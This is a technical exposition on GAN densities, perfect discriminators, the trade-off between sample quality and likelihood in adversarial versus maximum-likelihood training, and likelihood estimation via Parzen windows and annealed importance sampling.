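| Gaussian noise added to the output | Yes, and it is positive everywhere | Generally not exactly, because it requires an integral over all latent codes |
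| No added noise, equal dimensions, invertible | Yes | Yes, with the ordinary change-of-variables rule |
| No added noise, equal dimensions, not invertible | Yes | Generally not, because it requires every code that produces x |
| No added noise, more latent dimensions than outputs | Yes | Generally not, because it requires an integral over a surface of codes |
| No added noise, and either fewer latent dimensions than outputs or a Jacobian that loses rank over an open set | No | No |

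Variational autoencoders belong in the first row because the noise in their output gives them a density, even though their latent code is often short. *Nonparametric Deconvolution and Denoising using Simulation Based Inference* proves that any noise with a bounded density gives the output a density, whatever the generator.

Normalising flows belong in the second row. They use layers that are easy to invert and whose Jacobian determinants are quick to compute, because both operations could otherwise take too much computation for an invertible map with millions of dimensions.

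When the latent code has more dimensions than the output, infinitely many codes can give the same x. For example, if G adds two independent standard Gaussian numbers, the codes that produce x = 0 form a line. The integral over this line is easy to compute and gives a density of about 0.282 at x = 0. For a deep network, the surface of codes that produce a given x has no such simple description.

The last row includes some generators with enough latent dimensions. For example, the single ReLU G(z) = max(z, 0) with a standard Gaussian prior maps every negative z to 0, so half the probability is at one point and the distribution has no density. Equal latent and output dimensions are therefore not enough to show that a density exists without also checking the Jacobian. Progressive GAN and StyleGAN are in the last row because they have too few random inputs. The generators that Lin and colleagues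 trained with latent codes as large as the image can avoid that problem.

### Training without the density

A normalising flow trained by maximum likelihood needs the density of each training example at every step, so its designers must keep the density computable. Adversarial training doesn't need these densities, and Chen notes that a GAN's generator therefore needs neither an inverse nor a Jacobian determinant. Designers can use a short latent code and any differentiable network, even if the result has no density. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit p_g(x) among the method's main disadvantages.

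A generator trained adversarially can still have a density. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) analyses GANs whose generators are smooth, invertible maps with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The latent codes are uniformly distributed over a unit cube, so the density at an output y is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of the inverse map at y. The adversarial objective does not use this formula, but anyone who could invert the trained generator could apply it.

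### Why a perfect discriminator exists

The formula for the optimal discriminator, p_data/(p_data + p_g), assumes that both distributions have densities. Arjovsky and Bottou studied the case where the distributions lie on low-dimensional surfaces and so have no densities.

Suppose real and generated samples occupy two separate, bounded regions, with a smallest distance δ between them. A discriminator can output 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real region and 0 everywhere within δ/3 of the generated region, and change smoothly in the gap. It classifies every sample correctly, but its output is constant around each sample, so its gradient there is zero and gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

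A perfect discriminator can exist even if the surfaces cross. Suppose the generator produces the parabola and the real data are spread continuously along the line where both coordinates are equal. The two curves meet at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the probability that a sample lands exactly on either point is zero. Every other point on either curve is some distance from the other curve, so the discriminator can be correct and constant around it.

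Arjovsky and Bottou proved the general result for two surfaces with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. They assumed that the probability is spread continuously over each surface and that the surfaces do not "perfectly align", which rules out surfaces that coincide over a stretch or touch without properly crossing. They consider the assumption about alignment safe in practice because a random shift of both surfaces, however small, removes any such alignment with probability 1.

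The perfect discriminator assigns 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated sample, so the game's score is 0, its highest possible value. The score with an optimal discriminator equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as derived in the previous section, so the divergence is log 2 (about 0.693 nats), its maximum.

The definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also gives log 2. On the surface containing the real data, the generator contributes negligibly to the equal mixture of the two distributions, so the mixture has half the probability of the real distribution and the log ratio of real to mixture is log 2 everywhere. The same holds for the generator's distribution on its own surface. The KL divergences between the two distributions are infinite in both directions, because each distribution gives zero probability to nearly everything the other produces.

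As with the parallel segments in the previous section, none of these values depends on the distance between the surfaces. A generator whose faces differ imperceptibly from real ones can have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as one that produces meaningless patterns. The divergence would still be log 2 if real images had a density throughout pixel space instead of lying on a thin surface, because a real image would fall on the generator's surface with probability zero.

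Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment with frozen generators, described in the previous section, fits this prediction. The new discriminators' error fell quickly toward zero, and their accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates. The error fell even against the generator that had been trained the longest, whose samples looked remarkably good.

*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) argues that this problem follows more directly from training on a finite dataset than from thin surfaces. Li and Malik (2018) explain why in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*. Because the training set is finite, a generator with a density has zero probability of producing any of its exact points. An unrestricted discriminator could memorise those points and reject everything else. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training set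 and any such generator is therefore log 2, however good the generator is.

In Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, the discriminator's success within 50 updates is some evidence against memorisation, since it had little time to learn individual images. Still, near-perfect accuracy on training images does not by itself prove that the generator lacks a density. Li and Malik recommend returning to maximum likelihood, which remains meaningful with a finite dataset because it requires only the model's density at the training examples, but an ordinary GAN does not provide that density.

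Winterhalder notes that if the data and the generator both have densities, the ratio p_data/p_g is well defined even when the generator's density is too hard to compute. A discriminator can then estimate the ratio from samples. When the generator has no density, adding noise to both real and generated samples makes the distributions overlap and restores a useful gradient. When the noise is small, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient has approximately the same effect, which helps explain why the penalties described in the previous section stabilise training. If the noise or penalty is used only in training, the finished generator's samples contain no added noise and still have no density in pixel space.

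## Why sharp samples and good likelihoods come apart

Realistic samples are unreliable evidence that a GAN's generator gives real images a high likelihood. This likelihood is usually hard to check because the GAN's density is missing or too hard to compute. When researchers built GANs whose generators had a computable density, adversarial training improved the samples and worsened the likelihood.

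### What each objective penalises

Suppose a model matches the data except that 10% of its samples are meaningless patterns. Its density at each real image is then 90% of the correct value, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.105 nats per image, whatever the patterns look like. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) points out that maximum likelihood measures how much probability a model puts outside the data, but not where.

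Suppose the model produces no meaningless patterns but omits one kind of image that makes up 10% of the data. The KL divergence from the data to the model is then infinite, so maximum likelihood training favours mode-covering models, which spread their probability over all the data. If such a model is not flexible enough to follow the shape of the data, it also puts probability on the empty space between different kinds of image.

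The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.036 nats in both cases, out of a maximum of 0.693, so an optimal discriminator would penalise meaningless patterns and missing images equally, and only slightly.

In practice the penalties are less equal, because the generator receives its gradient only through its own samples. A meaningless sample gets a low score and a gradient that can improve it, but if the generator never produces some kind of image, that omission can affect training only if the discriminator's scores draw other samples towards the missing kind. Lucas and colleagues conclude that sample quality alone drives adversarial training, since the discriminator's average over real images does not depend on the generator's parameters. This conclusion is too strong for an optimal discriminator, whose scores on generated samples are enough to supply the full gradient of the Jensen–Shannon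 divergence, but it better describes the limited discriminators that researchers train.

The choice of objective matters most when the model cannot fit the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimising the KL divergence gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the data and much empty space, while minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave one that fitted a single cluster and missed other parts of the data. But the difference can be small. In a similar one-dimensional test in *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016), the best-fitting Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1.83 under KL and 1.75 under Jensen–Shannon.

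### How pixel-wise noise causes blur

Many variational autoencoders turn a latent code into a mean image and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The noise must account for any detail the code does not determine.

At an edge in a real image, two neighbouring pixels are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the latent code does not record which pair occurs. The maximum likelihood fit gives each pixel a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean image is therefore grey where every real image has a sharp edge, and the noise adds speckle without restoring the edge. Each real pair has a log-density of about −1.45 nats under this fit.

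A sharper model that always outputs (0, 1) with a noise width of 0.1 would give half the real images a log-density of 2.77 nats and the other half −97.2 nats, for an average of −47.2. Maximum likelihood training therefore strongly favours the grey version. Adversarial training favours the sharper one, because a discriminator can easily detect grey pixels, which never occur in the real data, while a single (0, 1) pair looks like a real image. Lucas and colleagues describe the same conflict in full-sized models, where adversarial training drives the noise towards zero and leaves some of the data uncovered, which maximum likelihood then penalises heavily.

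The blur comes from the model's limits as well as its objective. If the latent code contained one more number to indicate either (0, 1) or (1, 0), the model could keep the noise width of 0.1 and give every real image a log-density of about 2.07 nats. Maximum likelihood training would then push the model towards sharp edges instead of grey ones.

### A lookup table and a mixture with noise

Theis and colleagues used two simple constructions to show that sample quality and likelihood are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

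The first is a lookup table. It picks a stored training image at random and adds Gaussian noise too faint to see, so its samples look like real photographs. Its likelihood on new photographs is poor because they fall far outside the narrow Gaussians around the stored images. Suppose the stored image closest to a new CIFAR-10 photograph differs from it by 0.1 in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the negative log-likelihood is about 75 bits per dimension on the original 0–255 colour scale, compared with 8 for a uniform model. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the negative log-likelihood to about 6.7 bits per dimension but makes the samples visibly grainy.

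The second construction has the opposite fault. Take a model p with an excellent likelihood and a model q that produces white noise, and draw from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time. Nearly all the samples are worthless, but the log-density at any image x is

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The mixture therefore loses at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image. That is about 0.002 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions. The two best networks in the 2016 comparison described earlier differed by 0.07 bits per dimension, more than 30 times as much.

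If q is the lookup table instead of white noise, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. Almost any model can therefore be made to produce realistic samples with almost no loss in log-likelihood.

Theis and colleagues did not conclude that likelihood is useless. The mixture with white noise would still work well for removing noise from a photograph or filling in missing pixels. Given a real image, the probability that it came from p and not q is

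σ(log p(x) − log q(x) − log 99)

where σ is the sigmoid function. If p scores 3 bits per dimension and q scores 8, log p(x) exceeds log q(x) by more than 10,000 nats, so the log 99 hardly matters and p determines the result.

Both constructions are artificial, and sample quality used to follow likelihood fairly well. Li and Malik explain this in terms of precision, the ability to produce plausible samples, and recall, the ability to represent all the data. When every model was trained by maximum likelihood, none could leave out part of the data without a severe penalty. Recall was therefore roughly fixed, and better samples indicated a better model. A GAN can leave out data, so its samples may be better because it represents less of the data.

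### One generator trained both ways

Ordinary GANs and likelihood-based models differ in both architecture and training, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes the difference in their samples. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, avoided this problem by using a generator whose density can be computed exactly, a normalising flow. The same network can then be trained by maximum likelihood, adversarially or with both objectives.

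Grover and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty for adversarial training. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they measured samples with the MODE score, a variant of the Inception score that also compares the mix of generated digits with that in the training data. Better results have a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) and higher sample scores.

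| Training | CIFAR-10 NLL, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 Inception score | MNIST NLL, nats | MNIST MODE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 | −3,335 | 7.42 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 | −1,604 | 9.24 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 | −3,343 | 9.37 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the Inception score achieved by maximum likelihood training, but it gave a worse likelihood than a uniform model, which learns nothing from the data and scores 8.00 bits per dimension. Training with both objectives gave intermediate results. On MNIST, the combination was best on both measures, and Grover and colleagues suggest that each objective may have helped regularise or stabilise the other.

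The conflict between sample quality and likelihood is larger than the table shows, because each likelihood comes from the version of the model that did best on validation data, while each sample score is the highest reached at any time during training. On MNIST, the adversarial model with the best MODE score had a negative log-likelihood of 26,350 nats, rather than the −1,604 in the table. A uniform model would have a negative log-likelihood of 0, since the pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

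During adversarial training, the negative log-likelihood rose on both the training and validation images, and the two curves stayed close together, so overfitting does not explain the falling likelihood. The critic's loss levelled off after a few iterations, so a user who monitored only that loss would have missed the decline.

Grover and colleagues also built a version of Theis and colleagues' lookup table, which places a Gaussian around each training image. At some noise widths, it beat the adversarially trained flow on both likelihood and sample scores. On CIFAR-10, for example, a width of 0.07 gave a higher Inception score than the flow. Since the lookup table only copies training images and adds noise, this comparison also shows that a high Inception score is weak evidence of a good generative model.

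Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, ran a similar experiment on 32 × 32 photographs of faces. Real NVP is the type of flow that Grover and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training produced more coherent faces, especially with a shallow generator, which learned only locally coherent patches under maximum likelihood. But the adversarially trained model's likelihood on real faces again fell below that of a uniform model. All 19,867 validation images had low densities, so the poor average was not due to a few outliers.

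The adversarially trained flow assigned very high densities to its own samples, with an average negative log-likelihood of −1.12 bits per dimension. The flow trained by maximum likelihood had similar scores on its own samples (4.35) and on real validation images (4.27).

Danihelka and colleagues then ran each flow backwards to find the latent code of every validation image. If a flow matched the data, these codes would follow its prior, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. In the first two dimensions, their standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 after maximum likelihood training, but 3.95 and 8.96 after adversarial training. The adversarially trained generator could produce every real face in principle, but many required latent codes it would almost never draw.

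These tests may exaggerate how poor the samples from likelihood-trained models are. Lucas and colleagues measured an Inception score of 4.5 for a published Real NVP model on CIFAR-10, well above the 2.92 in *Flow-GAN* but below the 5.76 from adversarial training. Both experiments used small images and early critics. Danihelka and colleagues suggested that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect the excessive correlations between pixels in the adversarial samples.

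### How adversarial training flattens the generator

A flow has as many latent numbers as pixel values, so it avoids the dimension problem of an ordinary GAN, but adversarial training still pushes it towards a similar result. In the later version of *Flow-GAN*, Grover and colleagues examined the Jacobian's singular values, which are the factors by which the generator stretches or shrinks a small region in different directions. The product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant.

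On MNIST, the average log-determinant was −4,170 after maximum likelihood training, −5,184 with both objectives and −15,588 after adversarial training. Over 784 dimensions, this gives a typical singular value of about 0.005 for maximum likelihood and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for adversarial training. The singular values also varied much more after adversarial training. The adversarially trained generator therefore squeezed its samples into a region that was extremely thin in many directions, although it was still invertible.

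This explains why the samples have high density and real images have low density. In the change-of-variables rule, log p(x) equals log p(z) minus the log-determinant. For a sample from the generator, z is a typical draw from the prior, and the very negative log-determinant makes the density high. A real image usually lies slightly outside the thin region. If the generator shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, an image that is off by 0.01 in that direction has a latent code shifted by 10. With a standard Gaussian prior, a shift of 10 from the centre lowers log p(z) by 50 nats, and an image can be slightly off in hundreds of directions.

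Good samples do not seem to require extreme flattening. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, a 2018 study of ordinary GANs, measured the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. It usually rose quickly at the start of training, then either levelled off or kept growing. The condition number was closely related to the Inception score and the FID. Limiting it during training improved the average of both scores and reduced their variation between runs.

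Researchers can measure the condition number without computing the full Jacobian, which would have more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 flow. *MIMFlow* (2026), a paper on an image generator based on a normalising flow, finds the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretching. It finds the smallest singular value by repeatedly solving a related system of linear equations.

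### Combining the two objectives

If likelihood training covers the data and adversarial training improves the samples, a model trained with both might achieve good likelihoods and good samples. *Flow-GAN* achieved this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) reports that the method was very hard to train when tried with several GANs that generate images of a chosen class.

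Lucas and colleagues attributed much of the conflict between sharp samples and good likelihoods to pixel-wise Gaussian noise. They instead applied Gaussian noise to learned features, which a small invertible network then converts to pixels. Independent noise on the features can become a coordinated change in the image, such as a shifted edge. Because the network is invertible, the change-of-variables rule still gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of each image.

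The model learns from this bound and from a discriminator. The generator minimises the average of log[(1 − D)/D] over its samples. With an optimal discriminator, (1 − D)/D equals p_g/p_data, so this average is KL(p_g ‖ p_data), which penalises unrealistic samples. The likelihood part lowers an upper bound, up to a constant, on KL(p_data ‖ p_g), which penalises the model for failing to cover parts of the data.

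Lucas and colleagues compared five versions on CIFAR-10. The plain GAN has no density, so they added noise to its output and trained a second network to estimate a bound on the likelihood.

| Model | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | about 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| Variational autoencoder with invertible network | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
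| Both objectives, noise on pixels | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
| Both objectives, noise on features | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |

The invertible network accounted for only about 1.4% of the weights, but it improved every score. Trained with both objectives, the model produced better samples than the GAN and had a better likelihood than the ordinary autoencoder. The objectives still conflicted somewhat, since adding the discriminator raised the negative log-likelihood from 3.5 to 3.9 bits per dimension, or more than 1,200 bits per image. A version with a more elaborate invertible network returned to 3.5 bits per dimension and kept an Inception score of 6.9, while a wider generator reached a score of 8.2 at 3.8 bits per dimension.

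The method did worse on more varied data. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, it scored 4.90 bits per dimension, compared with 3.69 for the best likelihood-trained flow in the comparison. Its Inception score was 8.5, compared with 10.9 for a purely adversarial model.

### Counting distinct images

Low likelihoods do not reveal how many different images a generator can produce. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated this number with the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. More generally, if a generator produces N images with equal probability, a batch of s samples contains a duplicate with probability of about

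1 − exp(−s² / 2N)

Duplicates therefore become likely once s is close to the square root of N. In the test, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks them for near-duplicates. The researchers repeat this with new batches. If about half the batches of size s contain duplicates, N is roughly s².

Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 were enough to find near-duplicates, which implies roughly 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to latent codes, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million.

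A GAN that generates CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class needed batches of 500 aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships before duplicates became likely, but only 50 cars or frogs. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 2,500 distinct cars, although the dataset contains 6,000. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator had lost variety without memorising its data. The usual check for memorisation, which looks for the nearest training image, is weak evidence by itself, because Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels could change which training image was nearest.

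Earlier theoretical work had predicted this loss of variety. If a discriminator has n parameters, a generator that produces only about n log n different images can come close to the best possible value of the training objective. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes and found that variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that researchers can in principle avoid the problem by designing discriminators that are especially good at recognising the output of the type of generator they are trained against.

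The birthday test has limits. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time would often show duplicates in a batch of 20, even if its other outputs were extremely varied. Arora and Zhang also could not apply the test properly to variational autoencoders, because the generated faces were too blurry for a person to judge whether two were the same. The test therefore provides no direct evidence that likelihood training gives more variety. The more recent R3GAN omitted no kind of image in StackedMNIST, but that result does not show how many different images of each kind it can produce.

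### Does the divergence explain sharpness?

In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow rejected a common explanation for sharp GAN samples, which is that GANs minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence while variational autoencoders minimise a bound on the KL divergence from the data to the model. He had once believed this explanation, and he rejected it partly because of the results in *f-GAN*.

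Nowozin and colleagues had shown how to train a GAN with any member of a large family of divergences. Each has the form

∫ p_g(x) f(p_data(x) / p_g(x)) dx

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(p_data ‖ p_g), the divergence that maximum likelihood training minimises. A discriminator estimates a lower bound on the chosen divergence from samples, so the generator still does not need a density.

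Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka trained the same network on 168,103 photographs of classrooms with the original GAN objective, the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. They judged the three sets of samples "equally realistic". Goodfellow noted that GANs trained on the KL divergence also tended to produce only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode dropping. The reverse divergence, KL(p_g ‖ p_data), does not explain this either, since it favours covering as many kinds as the model can represent, and GANs often cover fewer. Goodfellow concluded that mode dropping probably comes from a defect in the training procedure.

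This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Nowozin and colleagues compared the samples by eye and showed only 16 from each model. They also recommended changing the generator's update in a way that departs from the stated divergence. More importantly, the true KL divergence is infinite when the generator's samples lie on a thin surface. Training can only have minimised what a limited discriminator could measure, which may have been similar in all three cases.

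Goodfellow suggested two other possible explanations: GAN samples may be sharper because the generators do not add independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, or because training with a discriminator involves different approximations from other methods. The experiments with flows favour the second explanation. Those generators added no pixel noise under either objective, but their samples improved when a critic replaced the exact likelihood. *f-GAN* changed the divergence but kept the discriminator, and the samples looked much the same. These results suggest that learning from a discriminator matters more than which divergence it is supposed to estimate.

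Diffusion models, however, produce sharp images without a discriminator, using an objective derived from a likelihood bound. They too learn to predict averages, but at many noise levels. In the two-pixel example, suppose a noisy image has the values (0.4, 0.6). If the noise has a width of 1, the original could easily have been either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the best prediction is a nearly grey (0.45, 0.55). If the width is 0.2, the original was almost certainly (0, 1), and the best prediction is about (0.01, 0.99). By removing noise gradually, the model can settle on one possibility before it draws a sharp edge.

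A one-step generator has no such intermediate stages, which may be why an adversarial loss helped *ImageRAGTurbo* most with a single step.

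## Adding noise to the generator and estimating the likelihood

Most GANs have no density in pixel space, but a user can give a trained generator one by adding Gaussian noise to its output. This density is an integral over all latent codes, which is hard to estimate, and its value depends on how much noise the user adds.

### The noisy model and the choice of σ

To draw a sample from the noisy model, draw a latent code z, compute G(z) and add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. With this observation noise, an image x has the density

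p_σ(x) = ∫ N(x; G(z), σ²I) p(z) dz

where N(x; G(z), σ²I) is the density at x of a round Gaussian centred on G(z). If x has D pixel values and lies a distance d from G(z), the logarithm of this Gaussian density is

−d²/(2σ²) − D log σ − (D/2) log 2π

The first term penalises distance. An image 0.5 away from the generator's output loses 12.5 nats if σ is 0.1, but only 0.5 nats if σ is 0.5. The second term instead penalises wider noise, because it spreads the same probability over a larger volume. For a 28 × 28 pixel image at a distance of 0.5, the two terms combine as follows.

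| σ | Penalty for distance, nats | Log of the Gaussian density, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −178 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 1,072 |
| 0.018 | 386 | 2,043 |
| 0.001 | 125,000 | −120,305 |

The log-density is highest when σ equals d/√D, the typical error per pixel, which is about 0.018 here. Below that, the penalty for distance soon dominates.

The choice of σ can also change which of two images is more probable. Suppose image A lies 0.5 from the generator manifold, close to outputs that the generator often produces. Image B lies on the manifold, in a region where the log density of outputs is 5 nats lower than near A. If the manifold is nearly flat around both images, B has the higher density at σ = 0.1, because A's distance from the manifold lowers its log density by 12.5 nats. At σ = 0.5, the same distance lowers it by only 0.5 nats, so A has the higher density.

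Training an ordinary GAN does not involve σ, so researchers choose it afterwards, usually as the value that gives validation images the highest average log-likelihood.

### Parzen windows

The simplest way to estimate the integral is to draw K latent codes from the prior, place a Gaussian of width σ around each generated sample, and average the densities of these Gaussians at x:

(1/K) × the sum of N(x; G(z), σ²I) over the K codes

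This is a Parzen window estimate, also called a kernel density estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to evaluate the first GANs in 2014. It is correct on average, but a single estimate is accurate only if some samples land close to x.

The problem appears even with a single latent number. Let G(z) = z with a standard Gaussian prior, and take σ = 0.1 and x = 3. The exact log-density is −5.4 nats. The largest of 100 samples is typically about 2.5, and its distance of 0.5 from x lowers its log-density contribution by 12.5 nats. If no other sample contributes much, the estimate is about −15.7 nats, which is 10 nats too low. Occasionally a sample lands almost exactly on 3 and makes the estimated density nearly nine times too high, which on average balances the many underestimates.

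With images, a sample close to x is far less likely. Theis and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to patches of only 6 × 6 pixels so that they could calculate the log-likelihood exactly. Even with very many samples, the Parzen estimate was still far from the correct value.

Theis and colleagues found that Parzen window estimates also fail to rank models correctly, which an inaccurate estimate could still do. They compared published scores on MNIST with two tests of their own. When they used real training images as the samples, the score was 243 nats, only slightly above the 225 nats of a GAN. They then grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters with k-means and used the clusters' average images as the samples. This crude model scored 313 nats, more than the real data, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity because it can produce only 10,000 different images.

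Averaging probably explains the high score. Two images of the same digit have different quirks, which add to the distance between them. An average image has lost most of these quirks, so it tends to lie closer to a new image than another real image does. Parzen window estimates therefore give high scores to typical, smooth samples, and Theis and colleagues recommend against using these estimates to evaluate generative models.

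### Annealed importance sampling

A more accurate method moves each latent code gradually towards those that could have produced x. Radford Neal described it in *Annealed Importance Sampling* (2001) as a way of drawing samples and estimating ratios of normalising constants. It uses a number β that rises from 0 to 1 and a matching series of unnormalised densities over latent codes:

f_β(z) = p(z) × N(x; G(z), σ²I)^β

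At β = 0, this is the prior. At β = 1, it is proportional to the posterior, which is the distribution of the codes that could have produced x. One run works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and set a weight w to 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount Δ and multiply w by N(x; G(z), σ²I)^Δ.
3. Move z by a random step designed so that codes already distributed according to f_β would stay that way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

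Averaging the final weights over several runs gives an estimate of p_σ(x). In the example with x = 3 and σ = 0.1, the codes centre on 1.5 when β is 0.01, on 2.73 when β is 0.1 and on 2.97 when β is 1, so no run depends on drawing a first code near 3 by chance.

To see why the weights give the density, let Z(β) be the integral of f_β over all codes. Z(0) is 1, because the prior is a proper density, and Z(1) is p_σ(x). If z follows the distribution for the current β, the factor in step 2 averages Z(β + Δ)/Z(β). Multiplying these ratios over all the steps cancels everything except Z(1)/Z(0), which is p_σ(x). In practice z lags behind the changing distribution, but Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) prove in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the final weight is still correct on average. More steps make the weights less variable. With a single step from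 0 to 1, the method is the same as a Parzen window estimate.

### A lower bound and a check

Researchers report the logarithm of the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is on average at or below log p_σ(x). Large overestimates are also rare. The chance of exceeding the true log-density by more than b nats is below e^(−b), or less than 1% for 5 nats, but no such limit applies to underestimates.

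Grosse and colleagues explain why an upper bound is harder to obtain than a lower bound. Finding some codes that explain x is enough for a lower bound, but an upper bound requires showing that no other important codes exist. The same difficulty prevents an exact calculation for most generators.

They avoid the problem by testing the method on images simulated from the noisy model. They know the latent code behind each such image x, and that code is an exact draw from the posterior. The procedure can then run in reverse from this code, with β falling from 1 to 0. The expected weight of a reverse run is 1/p_σ(x), so the negative log of the estimate from these runs is on average at or above log p_σ(x). Forward and reverse runs together enclose the true value, and Grosse and colleagues call the combination bidirectional Monte Carlo.

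A real photograph has no known latent code, so this check does not apply to it directly. A small gap on simulated images suggests that the estimates for real images are also accurate but does not guarantee it, especially if the real images lie much further from the generator manifold.

### GANs and variational autoencoders compared

In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) used annealed importance sampling to compare models of MNIST digits. They trained each of two generator architectures, with 10 and 50 latent variables, as a GAN, as a variational autoencoder (VAE) and as a generative moment matching network (GMMN), which learns to match statistics of the real data without a discriminator. Every model added spherical Gaussian noise of a fixed width to its output. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a uniform distribution over images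 would have a log-likelihood of 0 nats.

| Model and number of latent numbers | Annealed estimate, test images | Annealed estimate, training images | Parzen estimate, test images | Gap between forward and reverse runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 1,299 | 351 | 1.5 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 648 | 300 | 10.0 |
| GMMN-50 | 593 | 607 | 277 | 1.1 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 791 | 409 | 0.8 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 347 | 260 | 0.9 |
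| GMMN-10 | 347 | 359 | 263 | 0.6 |

All figures are in nats, and higher log-likelihoods are better. The annealed estimates used 16 runs of 10,000 steps for each image. The Parzen estimates used a million samples and took a similar amount of computing time. Both methods give lower bounds, so the higher figure is almost certainly more accurate.

With 50 latent numbers, the VAE scored 364 nats more than the GAN. Parzen estimates put this difference at only 51 nats. They also rank VAE-50 below VAE-10, although the annealed estimate for VAE-50 is 286 nats higher. The error in the Parzen estimates grows as σ shrinks, so anyone who uses them to tune σ will choose too much noise.

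Wu and colleagues could not tell the samples of GAN-10 and GAN-50 apart by eye, although the models' estimated log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats.

GAN-50 scored only 21 nats higher on training images than on test images, compared with 307 nats for VAE-50. The small gap is good evidence that the GAN had not memorised its training data, but it does not show a good fit, since GAN-50 scored far below VAE-50 on both sets.

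During training, the log-likelihood of GAN-50 rose from about 544 nats after 200 epochs to 626 after 1,000, whereas the likelihood of the adversarially trained flows from the previous section fell. The added noise may explain the difference, because it gives the distribution a minimum spread in every direction. Real images therefore no longer get a density near zero, even if the generator's samples barely vary in some directions.

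### What explains the difference of 364 nats

Of 100 samples from GAN-50, 37 were 1s and only one was a 2. This imbalance has little effect on the likelihood, because if a model produces a digit ten times too rarely, the log-likelihood of each image of that digit falls by only log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The noise model might also have explained the gap in scores, because the VAEs had trained with spherical Gaussian noise and the GANs had not. To test this, Wu and colleagues chose the best of five noise widths separately for each image. No actual model could do this, but the result is an upper limit on what a mixture of those widths could achieve. Choosing the widths this way raised GAN-50's score on validation images by 79 nats, from 623 to 703, much less than the gap between GAN-50 and VAE-50.

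That test used only noise of equal width at every pixel, which suits MNIST badly. Pixels near the border are almost always black, and after dequantisation they stay within 1/256 of zero. A density that fits such a pixel exactly has a value of 256, which adds 5.5 nats to the log-likelihood, while Gaussian noise with a width of 0.015 adds at most 3.3 nats. Over hundreds of border pixels, the shortfall can exceed 1,000 nats. Wu and colleagues also trained a VAE whose noise width could vary by pixel and by latent code, and it reached at least 2,200 nats. The noise model can therefore matter more than the choice between a GAN and a VAE, and the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare with more flexible noise.

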